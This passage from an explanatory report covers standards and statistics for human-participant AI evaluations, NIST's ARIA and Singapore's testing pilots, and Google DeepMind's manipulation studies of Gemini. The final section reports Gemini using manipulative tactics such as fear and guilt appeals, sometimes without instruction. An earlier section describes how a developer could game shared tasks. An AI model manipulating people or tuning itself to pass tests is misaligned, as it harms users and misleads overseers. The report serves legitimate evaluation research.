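Pooling matters because most studies are small. Together, ten studies of the median size in the RAND interviews would have about 550 people per group. If they had all measured the same thing, that would be enough to reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%.

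### Rules for designing a trial

Standards can govern how researchers design a study, which tasks and measures they use, what they report, and who is competent to run it. The most detailed proposal is for design. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines based on five principles. Three of these are construct, internal and external validity. The fourth is statistical conclusion validity, which is whether the data justify the claimed size and certainty of an effect. The fifth is transparency, so that outsiders can check what the researchers did.

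Under the guidelines, researchers register their plan before collecting data and name one main outcome. They measure participants' skill and AI experience before assigning them to groups, and they keep the model version fixed. They analyse participants in their assigned groups, even if some broke the rules. They also record harms in both groups, such as overreliance or loss of skill. Most of these steps cost little compared with recruiting participants.

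Much of this comes from medicine, where CONSORT is a checklist for reporting randomised trials and SPIRIT is its counterpart for trial plans. The CONSORT-AI extension adds 14 items for medical AI, such as the algorithm's version and how people interacted with it. Under SPIRIT-AI, researchers state in advance how they will handle model updates. Both extensions assume a medical product that stays the same and a regulator with established rules, and neither assumption holds for a general-purpose chatbot.

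Some of the 33 guidelines fix too much. One is to give both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for the control group. That suits a study of what the model adds, but a study of how a companion app affects its users should also test the app's voice, notifications and design. A standard should require researchers to state whether they are testing the model or the whole product, but leave the choice to them.

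The guidelines also concentrate on human performance, so they suit studies of misuse and productivity better than studies of dependence. They cover only experiments. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research, and it presents them as a starting point rather than a finished standard.

### Shared tasks and measures

Some researchers in the RAND interviews wanted a library of shared tasks. Good tasks are expensive to develop, and a consortium could spread the cost. Before a study began, its organisers would ask subject experts and decision-makers how well each task represents the ability it is meant to test, and record what they think different results would imply. This would make it harder to dismiss a task as unrealistic after it has produced an unwelcome result.

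The interviewees also suggested standard sets of tools for control groups in common settings, such as academic research or professional services. Each set would need a date, because ordinary tools keep changing.

Another problem is that nobody can check a stand-in for a dangerous task against the task itself. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes scoring tasks on several dimensions to measure how similar they are. Researchers would use a stand-in only if results on it predicted results on other, similar tasks. The suggested minimum is an R² of 0.25, meaning that the stand-in explains a quarter of the variation in people's results on the other task. That is a low bar, and a stand-in that passes it on harmless tasks may still fail to predict results on a dangerous one. But publishing the similarity scores would let critics see how far a team was extrapolating.

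Researchers also need a common way to express results. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends dividing the performance of people with AI by that of people without it, so that 1 means no change and 5 means a fivefold improvement. The ratio is easy to understand but misleading on its own. A rise from 0.1% to 0.5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give a ratio of 5. And if half the people without AI succeed, the ratio can't exceed 2.

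If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and the paper would treat this as a warning that AI has given people an entirely new ability. But in a small study, the control group can easily have no successes by chance. If 5% of people can do a task unaided, nobody will succeed in about 60% of control groups of ten. A standard should therefore require studies to report each group's success rate, from which readers can calculate any ratio or difference they need.

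In some fields of medicine, researchers agree on a few core outcomes that every trial of a condition should report, alongside any others the team chooses. Chatbot trials could do the same for outcomes such as dependence. They could all use the same short questionnaire and the same measure of behaviour, such as whether people keep using the system after the study, and each team could add its own measures.

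### Rules for reporting

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, ranging from the threat a test relates to through to how the developer interpreted the result. A report scores one point, half a point or nothing on each, and counts as detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it scores all 28 points. Some criteria cover information that companies seldom volunteer, such as which results would have changed their conclusion, whether staff disagreed about the risk, and how long the safety team had to consider the results before release.

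A developer could get full marks by completely describing a useless test, because the score measures only how clearly the test is reported. The scored criteria also apply only to benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. For human uplift studies, an appendix based on interviews with practitioners offers provisional, unscored advice. According to this advice, researchers should explain how they chose the task, what they meant by "novice", how they recruited people, how large an effect the study could detect, how they monitored rule-breaking, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

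*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a template for evaluation reports that both people and computers can read. Researchers must explain why they left any field blank. This rule is valuable because it lets readers distinguish a team that did not check for cheating from one that checked but chose not to disclose the result.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also gives a model sentence for stating a result. Applied to the laboratory trial of 153 novices, it would read roughly: among people with little laboratory experience, access to AI models changed the share who completed all three core tasks by −1.4 percentage points (interval about −10 to +7), compared with internet access alone, over eight weeks in summer 2025, and any wider claim needs more evidence. Readers are unlikely to mistake a result worded this way for proof that AI can or cannot help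 bioterrorists.

### Who is competent to run a study

Evaluators' competence has received less attention than study design or reporting. The 33 guidelines set a minimum level of agreement between people who grade participants' work, and STREAM's reporting criteria include graders' qualifications. Neither defines what a team must be able to do before anyone relies on its results.

The analysis alone leaves a lot to a team's judgment. The guidelines cite a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which independent researchers reanalysed data from published studies. They reached the same broad conclusion as the original study 74% of the time, but their estimates closely matched the original's only 34% of the time.

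Other industries have ways to check the competence of testing laboratories. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for it, and laboratories commonly demonstrate it by measuring identical samples and comparing the results. AI evaluators could do something similar by analysing the same anonymised trial data or labelling the same conversations, which would cost much less than a new trial. Judging whether a team can recruit suitable people, run a laboratory safely or look after a distressed participant would still require inspection or a track record.

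### What official bodies have covered

Governments have started with the tests that are easiest to standardise. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Best Practice* in July 2026 as guidance for outside evaluators. It covers only automated evaluations, in which a program or another model grades the answers. It excludes human uplift studies, for which it refers readers to RAND's preliminary suggestions, and tests of propensity, or how often a model behaves in a certain way. It therefore offers little help with either half of a study of manipulation.

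The network had a practical reason for this choice, since new evaluators will probably run automated tests first. But it also warns in its guidance that automation can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. Standards could have the same effect, because if official guidance covers only automated tests, a developer can follow every official rule without studying users.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a broader standard for testing AI. NIST's *Outline* of July 2025 put specific testing methods in an appendix, partly because some were not mature enough for the main text. In August 2026, NIST still listed the project as an outline. When the full draft is ready, NIST will submit it to a standards organisation, which may change it. NIST has also tried out tests with people in its separate ARIA pilot.

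Older international standards do deal with human participants. ISO/IEC 25062 gives a common format for reporting usability tests, including who took part, what they did and how well they did it. ISO 14155 covers clinical investigations of medical devices. Both would be useful models, but usability tests are usually short, and neither standard was written for a product that can change its behaviour halfway through a study. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act, mainly for systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. A protocol on emotional attachment to a general-purpose chatbot does not obviously fit within that work, even though the Act refers to standardised protocols for evaluating the most capable general-purpose models.

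### How sure should a study be?

For novel claims about what AI causes, the 33 guidelines set a significance threshold of 0.005, stricter than the 0.05 (a 5% risk of a false positive) that most fields use. They allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group.

A stricter significance threshold would reduce false positives. Suppose researchers run 1,000 studies, AI has a real effect in 100 of them, and each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At the 0.05 threshold, they will find 80 real effects and 45 false ones, so more than a third of their positive results will be wrong. At 0.005, with enough extra participants to keep the 80% chance of detection, they will have only four or five false positives, or about 5% of their positive results. This is a substantial benefit because early studies in a new field influence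 later work.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* has the opposite priority. In a misuse study, it argues, missing a real danger costs more than a false alarm. It therefore keeps the 0.05 threshold and raises the power to 95%. Using the sample-size formula from earlier, these are the numbers needed to detect a rise in success from 5% to 10%:

| Significance threshold | Power | People per group |
|---|---|---|
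| 0.05 | 80% | 432 |
| 0.005 | 80% | 733 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 715 |
| 0.005 | 95% | 1,091 |

The stricter threshold of 0.005 needs about 70% more people to reduce false positives, and the higher power needs about 66% more to reduce missed effects. If a team can recruit only 432 people per group and adopts the 0.005 threshold anyway, its power will fall from 80% to 50%, so it would miss a doubling of attackers' success rate half the time.

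The size of the effect matters far more than either setting. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety team. To detect a rise from 5% to 25% with 95% power, a study needs only 77 people per group, compared with 715 for a doubling. A developer could therefore meet a demanding standard for power with a small trial by declaring that nothing less than a fivefold improvement matters. A protocol should require researchers to state the smallest effect of concern in advance and justify it. It should not set one number for every harm, since a doubling might be tolerable for petty fraud but intolerable for biological weapons.

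To claim that a model is safe, researchers also need more than a non-significant result. The paper recommends equivalence testing, which requires them to show that the effect lies within limits set beforehand. In the laboratory trial, the interval ran from −10 to +7 points. That result would support a claim of safety for those tasks, models and novices if the team had decided in advance to tolerate a gain of up to 10 points, but not if the limit had been 3 points.

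### Describing how people use AI

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, doubt that these studies should aim for statistical power. They ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, who had no experience of biology laboratories. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use ChatGPT o1. Everyone attempted the same harmless three-stage task over about three days.

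On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT completed all the stages, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, four successes would still be split at least that unevenly about half the time. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, so the results are weak evidence of what either group could have done alone.

By watching people work, the researchers learned things that a success rate would not have shown. In an earlier version of the study, volunteers could talk to the AI and show it their workspace on video. Many found this distracting, and the AI often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The problem seemed to disappear with o1, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

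Romero-Severson and colleagues want studies to describe in detail what people do with AI and which mistakes they make at each stage. They argue that formal tests make no sense here because people vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. This is not a good argument against randomised trials. Random assignment already deals with differences between people, and more variation only means that the study needs more participants. Poor measures are a more serious problem, but they would undermine descriptive studies too.

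Their advice on design is more convincing. They recommend dividing a task into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the previous one. This would have improved the larger laboratory trial, where each step depended on the ones before. They also want tasks that few people can complete without AI, because a study can't detect an improvement if nearly everyone in the control group succeeds.

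Their rule for choosing a sample size is weaker. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, they suggest at least 100 people in the AI group, to catch successes that occur about 1% of the time. But an attacker's persistence does not determine how often AI helps people succeed. Even if the success rate were 1%, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one success.

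For the longer term, they propose that a consortium run one or more large studies to find exactly where AI helps, then turn those points into a benchmark for every new model. This plan is sensible, but finding where AI helps means comparing groups at each stage, which again requires statistical power. The two approaches can also share a trial, because under the 33 guidelines researchers should collect interviews, chat logs and screen recordings alongside the main outcome.

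Which approach should take priority depends on the decision. A developer deciding where to add a safeguard, or a team piloting a task, can learn a lot from watching ten people. A company that wants to justify releasing a model by claiming it gives attackers no meaningful help needs a study with high statistical power and a limit on the size of the effect it could have missed, which even close observation of ten people can't provide.

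The 0.005 threshold suits general claims that could influence laws and products for years, such as a first finding that chatbots make people lonelier. It is too strict for deciding when to introduce temporary safeguards. If a study finds a worrying effect with a p-value of 0.03, a regulator can reasonably ask for precautions while another team repeats the study, because the regulator can lift them if the effect turns out to be false.

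### Objections to standards

Agreeing on measures too early could lock in bad ones. High scores on medical exam questions, which would once have seemed a reasonable standard for health chatbots, did not predict how well real users would do. A weak official measure may be worse than none, because it gives developers something to pass. This is a good reason to start with reporting requirements, since a rule to state a task's time limit will still make sense after researchers abandon that task. Measures can be added later, with version numbers and review dates. The Transparency and Openness Promotion guidelines, which many journals use for open research, appeared in 2015 and had a major revision in 2025.

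Standards can also exclude small teams. The 33 guidelines demand large samples, several kinds of data and detailed planning, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues against a lighter version because strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. That is true of a study's conclusions, but if only companies and governments can meet a standard, there will be fewer independent studies to check their work. A team with 20 participants can still report its sample size honestly, and others may be able to pool its data.

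Shared tasks also create a risk that developers may train their models for the test. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests as a warning about safety claims in general. It applies especially well here because, although a developer can't prepare the participants in a human trial, it can make the model refuse requests that closely resemble the shared tasks while still helping with related ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping benchmark questions or answers private. A task library could likewise publish only its rules and a few examples. It could replace the private tasks regularly, keeping some old ones so that results can be compared over time. Independent experts would need access to the full set, because outsiders couldn't spot flaws in the private tasks.

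A single protocol may also fit some places badly. Simulated shoppers already match speakers of some English dialects better than others, and a questionnaire about dependence may mean something different in a country where most young adults live with their parents. Under the network's guidance, evaluators should always score outputs in the same way, but how strictly they standardise the prompts depends on what they want to learn. In a trial with people, this would mean fixing the core outcome and the scoring while letting participants use their own language and ask for help in their own way. Researchers would still have to check that a translated questionnaire measures the same thing as the original.

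The need for secrecy is the hardest objection to answer. A full description of a biological task could help an attacker, and some companies have commercial reasons to withhold details. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that these institutes review study plans and store them securely before data collection begins. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, so the statement should specify what the reviewer saw and whether it could have objected.

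Most of the missing information, such as the number of participants, the time limit and the tools available to the control group, is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Commercial secrecy also depends on bargaining power. One researcher in the RAND interviews said that contracts can protect the right to publish, but Paskov and colleagues note that this may not work for researchers who depend on a developer for access. A common standard would help those researchers because they could cite a rule instead of negotiating each time.

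### A minimum reporting list

A reader can use the following questions to check any interactive evaluation. They draw on the guidelines above and on problems in earlier studies, and most take a sentence or two to answer.

1. What harm or benefit does the study concern, and what decision should it inform? A misuse study should also describe the kind of attacker it has in mind.
2. How many people joined, finished and entered the analysis in each group? How did the researchers recruit them, and how much did they know about the subject and about AI?
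3. Which version of the model did they use, on what dates, with which tools and safeguards? Did anything change during the study?
4. What could the control group use, including AI features in search engines?
5. What was the task, how long did people have, and how much help did staff give? For conversations, how many sessions were there and how long did they last?
6. What was the main outcome, and did the researchers choose it before seeing the data? Did the people scoring it know who had used AI?
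7. What was the result in each group, and what is the interval around the difference?
8. What is the smallest effect that would matter, and what chance did the study have of detecting it?
9. How many people dropped out or broke the rules in each group, and how did the researchers find out?
10. Did anyone come to harm in either group, and did the researchers check again after the study ended?
11. If a model played the user or graded the conversations, which model was it, and how closely did its results match those of people? If the study used company records, how did the researchers choose the sample?
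12. Who paid for the study, who supplied the model, and could either of them block publication?
13. What have the researchers withheld, why, and who outside the team has seen it?

The list is useful even for a short and open report like the Los Alamos pilot. Romero-Severson and colleagues name the model, publish each participant's results, and disclose that OpenAI provided access to ChatGPT. But they do not report how much help each person received, which makes the success rates hard to interpret. They also define success as a laboratory test confirming the final product, which three people with AI and two without it achieved. Their overall totals are four and three, because those count everyone who finished the three stages within two attempts.

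## What happened when public bodies tried a common protocol?

Public bodies in the United States and Singapore have each tested a group of generative AI applications under a shared scheme. The American pilot gave every developer the same tasks and studied the conversations closely, while the Singaporean pilot let each organisation choose tests to suit its own product.

NIST named its pilot ARIA 0.1, after its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications, all chatbots built on language models.

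### Harmless stand-ins for serious risks

NIST did not want testers to extract real private data or information about weapons, so it wrote three harmless scenarios. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains what each one stood for. In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which represented privileged information such as private data or details of dangerous materials. In Meal Planner, it had to respect the user's diet and allergies. This scenario represented the risk that a system works worse for some groups than for others. In Pathfinder, a travel planner, the risk was that the chatbot would confidently state something false.

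An application could break a scenario's rules (its guardrail) by releasing prohibited content or withholding permitted content. A chatbot would therefore fail if it revealed the ending of a series or refused to discuss the series at all. This is a good rule, because otherwise a developer could get a perfect score by making its chatbot refuse everything.

It is less clear that the stand-in scenarios represent the real risks. Unlike an attacker, a viewer who asks for no spoilers wants the guardrail to hold. Developers also train models specifically to refuse dangerous requests, so how a model handles television spoilers may be a poor guide to how it handles questions about weapons. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) includes a plan to check in every round of testing whether the scenarios approximate the real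 risks.

### Scripts, red teamers and ordinary users

NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, a program sent fixed prompts to check that the application did what its developer claimed. In red teaming, people tried to make it break its guardrail. In field testing, people used it for its intended purpose, such as planning a trip.

The scripts NIST (2025) published are short, with three prompts for TV Spoilers, eight for Meal Planner and five for Pathfinder. Schwartz and colleagues expected the full programme to involve hundreds of red teamers and thousands of field testers, but the pilot was much smaller. In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe its public red-teaming exercise, held online in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 enrolled.

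NIST published example scores for three pairs of application and scenario. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the scoring method, which used ratings from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, along with expert annotations of 196 sessions. A session is one tester's conversation with one application.

### From a conversation to a score

For example, a field tester might want a week of dinners without nuts. The tester does not know which application they are using. They first chat with it about any subject, then ask for the meal plan and continue until they have what they need.

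Afterwards the tester fills in a questionnaire. They rate the information on seven-point scales, for example from inaccurate to accurate. They also say whether any of it conflicted with their diet and how likely they are to cook the meal.

Annotators then read the conversation and decide whether the chatbot broke its guardrail. NIST doesn't tell them whether the user was a script, a red teamer or a field tester, although they can often guess. If they find a violation, they also assess the quality of the content, the chatbot's style and the course of the conversation. Under the design document, they judge the usefulness of every conversation.

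NIST converts the answers to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the riskiest, and combines them in what it calls a measurement tree, with the individual answers at the bottom. For each level of testing, it summarises the answers to each question, then combines those summaries into one score from annotators and another from testers. The score for the level is the average of the two. Scripted tests have no human tester, so their score comes from annotators alone. The overall score is the highest of the three level scores.

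For the published Meal Planner application, the annotators' score in field testing was 3.56 and the testers' was 2.03, which average to 2.80. The application scored 6.30 on scripted prompts and 3.39 in red teaming, so its overall score was:

max(6.30, 3.39, 2.80) = 6.30

Using the highest of the three levels' scores prevents good results at one level from hiding bad results at another, which makes sense for a measure of risk. But it also lets one level determine the overall score, even if that level has the least data. Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scripted scores for this application came from small samples. Averaging the three levels would have given an overall score of 4.16.

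The choice between a mean and a median also affects the scores. For field testers' questionnaires, the published scores use the median across questions. The TV Spoilers application scored 5.00 on three of those questions, 1.67 on another and 0 on the last, which gives a median of 5.00 but a mean of 3.33. Using the mean at this step would have lowered the field-testing score from 4.29 to 3.46. Red teaming would then have been the highest-scoring level, and the overall score would have fallen from 4.29 to 3.55.

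### Why the levels disagreed

These are the published scores:

| Application and scenario | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns that comparisons between the applications are not meaningful, because each performed a different task. The table therefore does not show that A is safer than C. The scores also have no margins of error, so even differences within a row are uncertain.

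Application C did much worse on scripted prompts than with ordinary users. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the model may have handled automated prompts poorly, or that the prompts may not have resembled real use. The script supports the last explanation. It contains seven versions of the same request for hamburgers and hot dogs, including one for a vegetarian and one with the phrase "the more raw, the better". Some prompts begin with "Ok, thanks" regardless of the chatbot's previous reply, and one expresses surprise that the recipe contains no cheese, which would make no sense if the recipe included it.

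The levels also used different questions. Annotators answered five questions about scripted conversations, but the field-testing score includes two more questions for annotators and five for the testers. When only the five shared questions count, C scores 2.84 in field testing, still far below 6.30. Users' failure to notice problems cannot explain this gap, because all these answers came from annotators.

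Application B scored 2.29 on scripted prompts and 4.29 in field testing, but most of that gap disappears on the five shared questions, where its field-testing score is 2.88. All three applications scored about 7.4 in field testing on one of the extra annotator questions, which asked about low-value information. Because those scores hardly varied, the question raised every application's overall score without showing much about any of them.

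The other reason B scored high in field testing was that users were lukewarm about it. They rated it 5.00 for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, which appears to correspond to the neutral midpoint of the seven-point scale. They did not report that it revealed spoilers. On the annotators' question about broken guardrails, B scored lower in field testing (3.26) than on scripted prompts (5.00).

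A single score can therefore mislead readers about what went wrong. NIST was measuring validity and reliability, so it was reasonable to include helpfulness. But someone who remembered that spoilers stood for dangerous information might conclude from B's score of 4.29 that B often leaked secrets to ordinary users. Readers can catch this mistake by checking the tree, because NIST published the scores for each question as well as the total.

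### Seven annotators and 508 dialogues

Across the pilot, seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues, or about 226 per annotator. Four of them made 964 annotations on whether a guardrail had been broken, nearly two per dialogue. The design document called for a usefulness annotation on every dialogue, but the annotators made only 391, so at least 117 dialogues had none.

A larger study would need much more annotation. If 2,000 field testers each completed the three scenarios, they would produce 6,000 dialogues. At the pilot's rate, these would need about 18,700 annotations and more than 80 annotators with the same workload as those in the pilot.

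Annotators also found it difficult to decide the central question, whether a guardrail had been broken. Before calibration, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not decide 111 times. In another 223 cases, their answer to an earlier question meant they did not have to decide. After calibration, they answered yes 49 times and no 218 times. Excluding undecided answers, the share of violations was 29% before calibration and 18% after.

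In the design document, Schwartz and colleagues describe calibration as regular discussion of ambiguous cases, with a formal review to settle discrepancies by consensus. If annotators still disagreed, NIST planned to keep their separate answers instead of taking a majority vote. In *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, Amironesei also presents annotators' feedback as a way to refine the process. This calibration makes annotators apply the rules more consistently, but it does not check their answers against a known correct answer, and a persuasive annotator could lead the others to the wrong one.

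The 29% and 18% figures may cover different mixtures of dialogues, because there were 741 answers before calibration, including the undecided ones, and only 267 afterwards. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the first answers exaggerated the problem by that amount. The totals also don't show how often two people disagreed about the same dialogue. Measuring that would require comparing their answers to each dialogue before any discussion.

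Some of the difficulty comes from the task. Annotators have to know the plot of the series the user chose to recognise a spoiler, so NIST supplied reference material. They also have to notice when a chatbot withholds something harmless, which is harder than spotting a forbidden sentence.

NIST hoped to automate part of the annotation once it had validated the manual process. The calibrated answers could help test an automated judge, but 49 violations is a small sample. If a judge caught 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points.

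### Singapore's tests of real products

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations deploying generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the results. The applications included an airport's virtual assistant, a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports and a bank's system for drafting emails to clients.

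The pilot standardised the decisions that testers had to make, but not the tests. Each organisation first chose the risks that mattered most for its product. The hospital, for example, worried about wrong recommendations for patients, while a company with a recruitment tool worried about unfair bias. Testers then needed a measure, test data and a way to judge the output. This made the tests more relevant to each product than a general-knowledge quiz would have been, but the results cannot be pooled or compared.

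Ten of the 17 applications involved multi-turn chatbots, according to AI Verify Foundation. Most testers relied on fixed sets of questions written for the product. They used red teaming when they needed to vary their approach over several turns, sometimes with another model as the attacker. For Changi Airport's assistant, the firm PRISM Eval tested six areas of content safety. Another firm, Guardrails AI, simulated large numbers of ordinary requests to look for false statements, toxic content and needless refusals.

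Language models judged the output in 14 of the use cases, and human reviewers took part in 13. Testers needed people to decide what to test, invent realistic but unusual situations, assess small specialised tests and check the automated judges. AI Verify Foundation concludes that human evaluation alone is too slow to scale, but model judges need careful design and human calibration. ARIA's experience with 508 dialogues supports both points.

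In 12 of the 17 applications, a person was involved in the process, such as a bank employee who could check a draft before sending it. The measures that AI Verify Foundation lists, such as rates of hallucination and wrongful refusal, cover the application's output. They don't show whether the employee catches errors or becomes less careful after weeks of good drafts. If an organisation relies on human checking as a safeguard, it needs to test the employee and the application together.

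ARIA tested only in English, a gap Singapore had also worked on. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a red-teaming challenge on bias across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues report that the exercise produced data for new benchmarks.

### What came next, and what remains untested

In July 2025, Singapore followed its pilot with the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a continuing programme for organisations and testing firms. ARIA's future is less clear. GovCIO Media & Research interviewed NIST division chief Mark Przybocki about the programme's aims for *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. The article describes future rounds in which agencies or industries could adapt the scores to their own tolerance for risk. NIST's report also proposes weighting the questions and adding margins of error. But in June 2026, NIST's resource page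 for the programme, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, still listed only material from ARIA 0.1.

A second round of ARIA would not automatically give regulators a pass mark. NIST describes ARIA as research and says in the evaluation plan that it is not for oversight or certification. The method would need margins of error and evidence that its scenarios predict real harm before regulators could reasonably use a score to decide whether a product was acceptable.

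Neither pilot measured how using an application for weeks affects people. ARIA's field testers said whether they would probably cook a meal or take a trip, but NIST did not check whether they did. None of ARIA's three levels had a control group working without AI.

The rules for applications also made it impossible to study how a relationship between a user and an application develops across sessions. *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) let an application adapt to its user within a session but required it to return to the same starting state before the next one. This kept sessions comparable, but it removed the memory that many companion chatbots use to build familiarity.

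NIST had earlier considered a design with several thousand people, multiple sessions and control conditions. That design could have produced evidence about dependence if the applications had been allowed to keep information about their users between sessions.

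## How do companies use these studies when they decide on a release?

AI companies decide for themselves whether a product can go on sale. The American and Singaporean pilots did not make that decision for any product. Several companies have published a safety framework, a policy that links evaluation results to safeguards and release. Google DeepMind's framework centres on Critical Capability Levels, abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). It has since published an unusually full account of its manipulation tests on people.

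### Nine studies of manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covers nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants. The studies dealt with public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. An internal review board chaired by independent academics supervised them.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards, while the rest talked to Gemini for at least five turns. Both the cards and Gemini favoured one side. Gemini's hidden instructions gave it a goal. Under explicit steering, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Under non-explicit steering, they included no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. Participants then rated their view again and had two chances to act on it.

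In the policy studies, people could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about £3 to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to speak to an adviser and invest a £1 bonus in their plan. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, and could ask for a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and everyone had a debriefing with a compulsory quiz.

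The researchers measured changes of belief in two ways. People who began on the opposite side changed sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who were neutral or already agreed strengthened their view if they moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. These are some of the results, calculated from the published counts:

| Outcome | Information cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
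|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The paper gives these effects as odds ratios. The odds are the number of people who changed sides divided by the number who did not. In finance, explicit steering multiplied these odds by 3.44 (95% interval 2.63 to 4.51), although the share of people who changed sides did not quite double. The ratio was 2.10 for policy (1.64 to 2.69) and 1.42 for health (1.11 to 1.82).

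Gemini changed what people said more than what they did. It increased petition signing from 34% to about 40%, and more people invested their bonus after talking to it. But the differences in donations, requests for advice and supplement trials were too small to distinguish from chance.

The comparison with the cards measures the whole effect of talking to a one-sided chatbot, including any honest arguments it makes, so the researchers call this measure persuasive efficacy rather than manipulative efficacy. The difference between the two kinds of steering comes closer to measuring the effect of manipulation alone, and it was not statistically significant on most outcomes.

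### Differences between subjects and countries

In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, which announced the results, King (2026) writes that the AI was least effective on health. This finding depends heavily on the cards that the control group read. Explicit steering multiplied the odds of strengthening a view by 4.76 in finance and by 1.04 in health. Yet more people strengthened their view after talking to Gemini about health (59%) than about finance (49%). The ratios differ so much because the cards alone strengthened views for 58% of people in the health studies and 17% in the finance ones.

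The health cards were reviews from a focus group, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards. Gemini may also have been worse at discussing health. Participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive on that subject, and the researchers suggest its safety training could be the cause.

Results differed by country on every outcome in every subject. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed in five of 12. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action or spend money, even though their views strengthened less often.

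These comparisons combine people who read the cards with people who talked to Gemini. They show that the whole exercise affected people in India differently, but not that Gemini was more or less persuasive there. The policies and funds also varied by country. Still, a company planning to release a model in India has good reason not to rely on British participants alone.

### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

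The researchers also measured Gemini's propensity to manipulate by having a language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, so Gemini sometimes used such tactics without instructions to do so. But no outcome in the policy studies clearly differed between the two conditions.

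The tactics may still have had an effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference in the share of people who changed sides runs from 3 percentage points lower under explicit steering to 10 points higher. Explicit steering also changed more minds on health and strengthened more views on finance. The researchers did not count tactics in those conversations, so they can't tell whether the tactics were responsible. In the health studies, participants also found Gemini more knowledgeable under explicit steering, which might explain some of the difference.

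People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged another group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so cause and effect may be reversed. For example, Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

The count of tactics is also uncertain. The automated judge was correct on 94.8% of clear examples but only 57.3% of harder ones. On a small sample of the harder cases, its agreement with experts was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random mistakes would weaken any measured link between tactics and outcomes, so a more accurate judge might reveal a stronger link. With simulated users instead of people, the judge found tactics in 64.5% of replies under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit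 steering, both more than twice the rates in real conversations.

A company that tests only a model's output could therefore draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose it retrains a model to use manipulative tactics in 9% of replies instead of 30%. A propensity test would show a large improvement, but the policy studies give little reason to expect that many fewer people would change their minds. The model could still persuade them with many one-sided facts, much as the AI in the Oxford experiments seems to have done.

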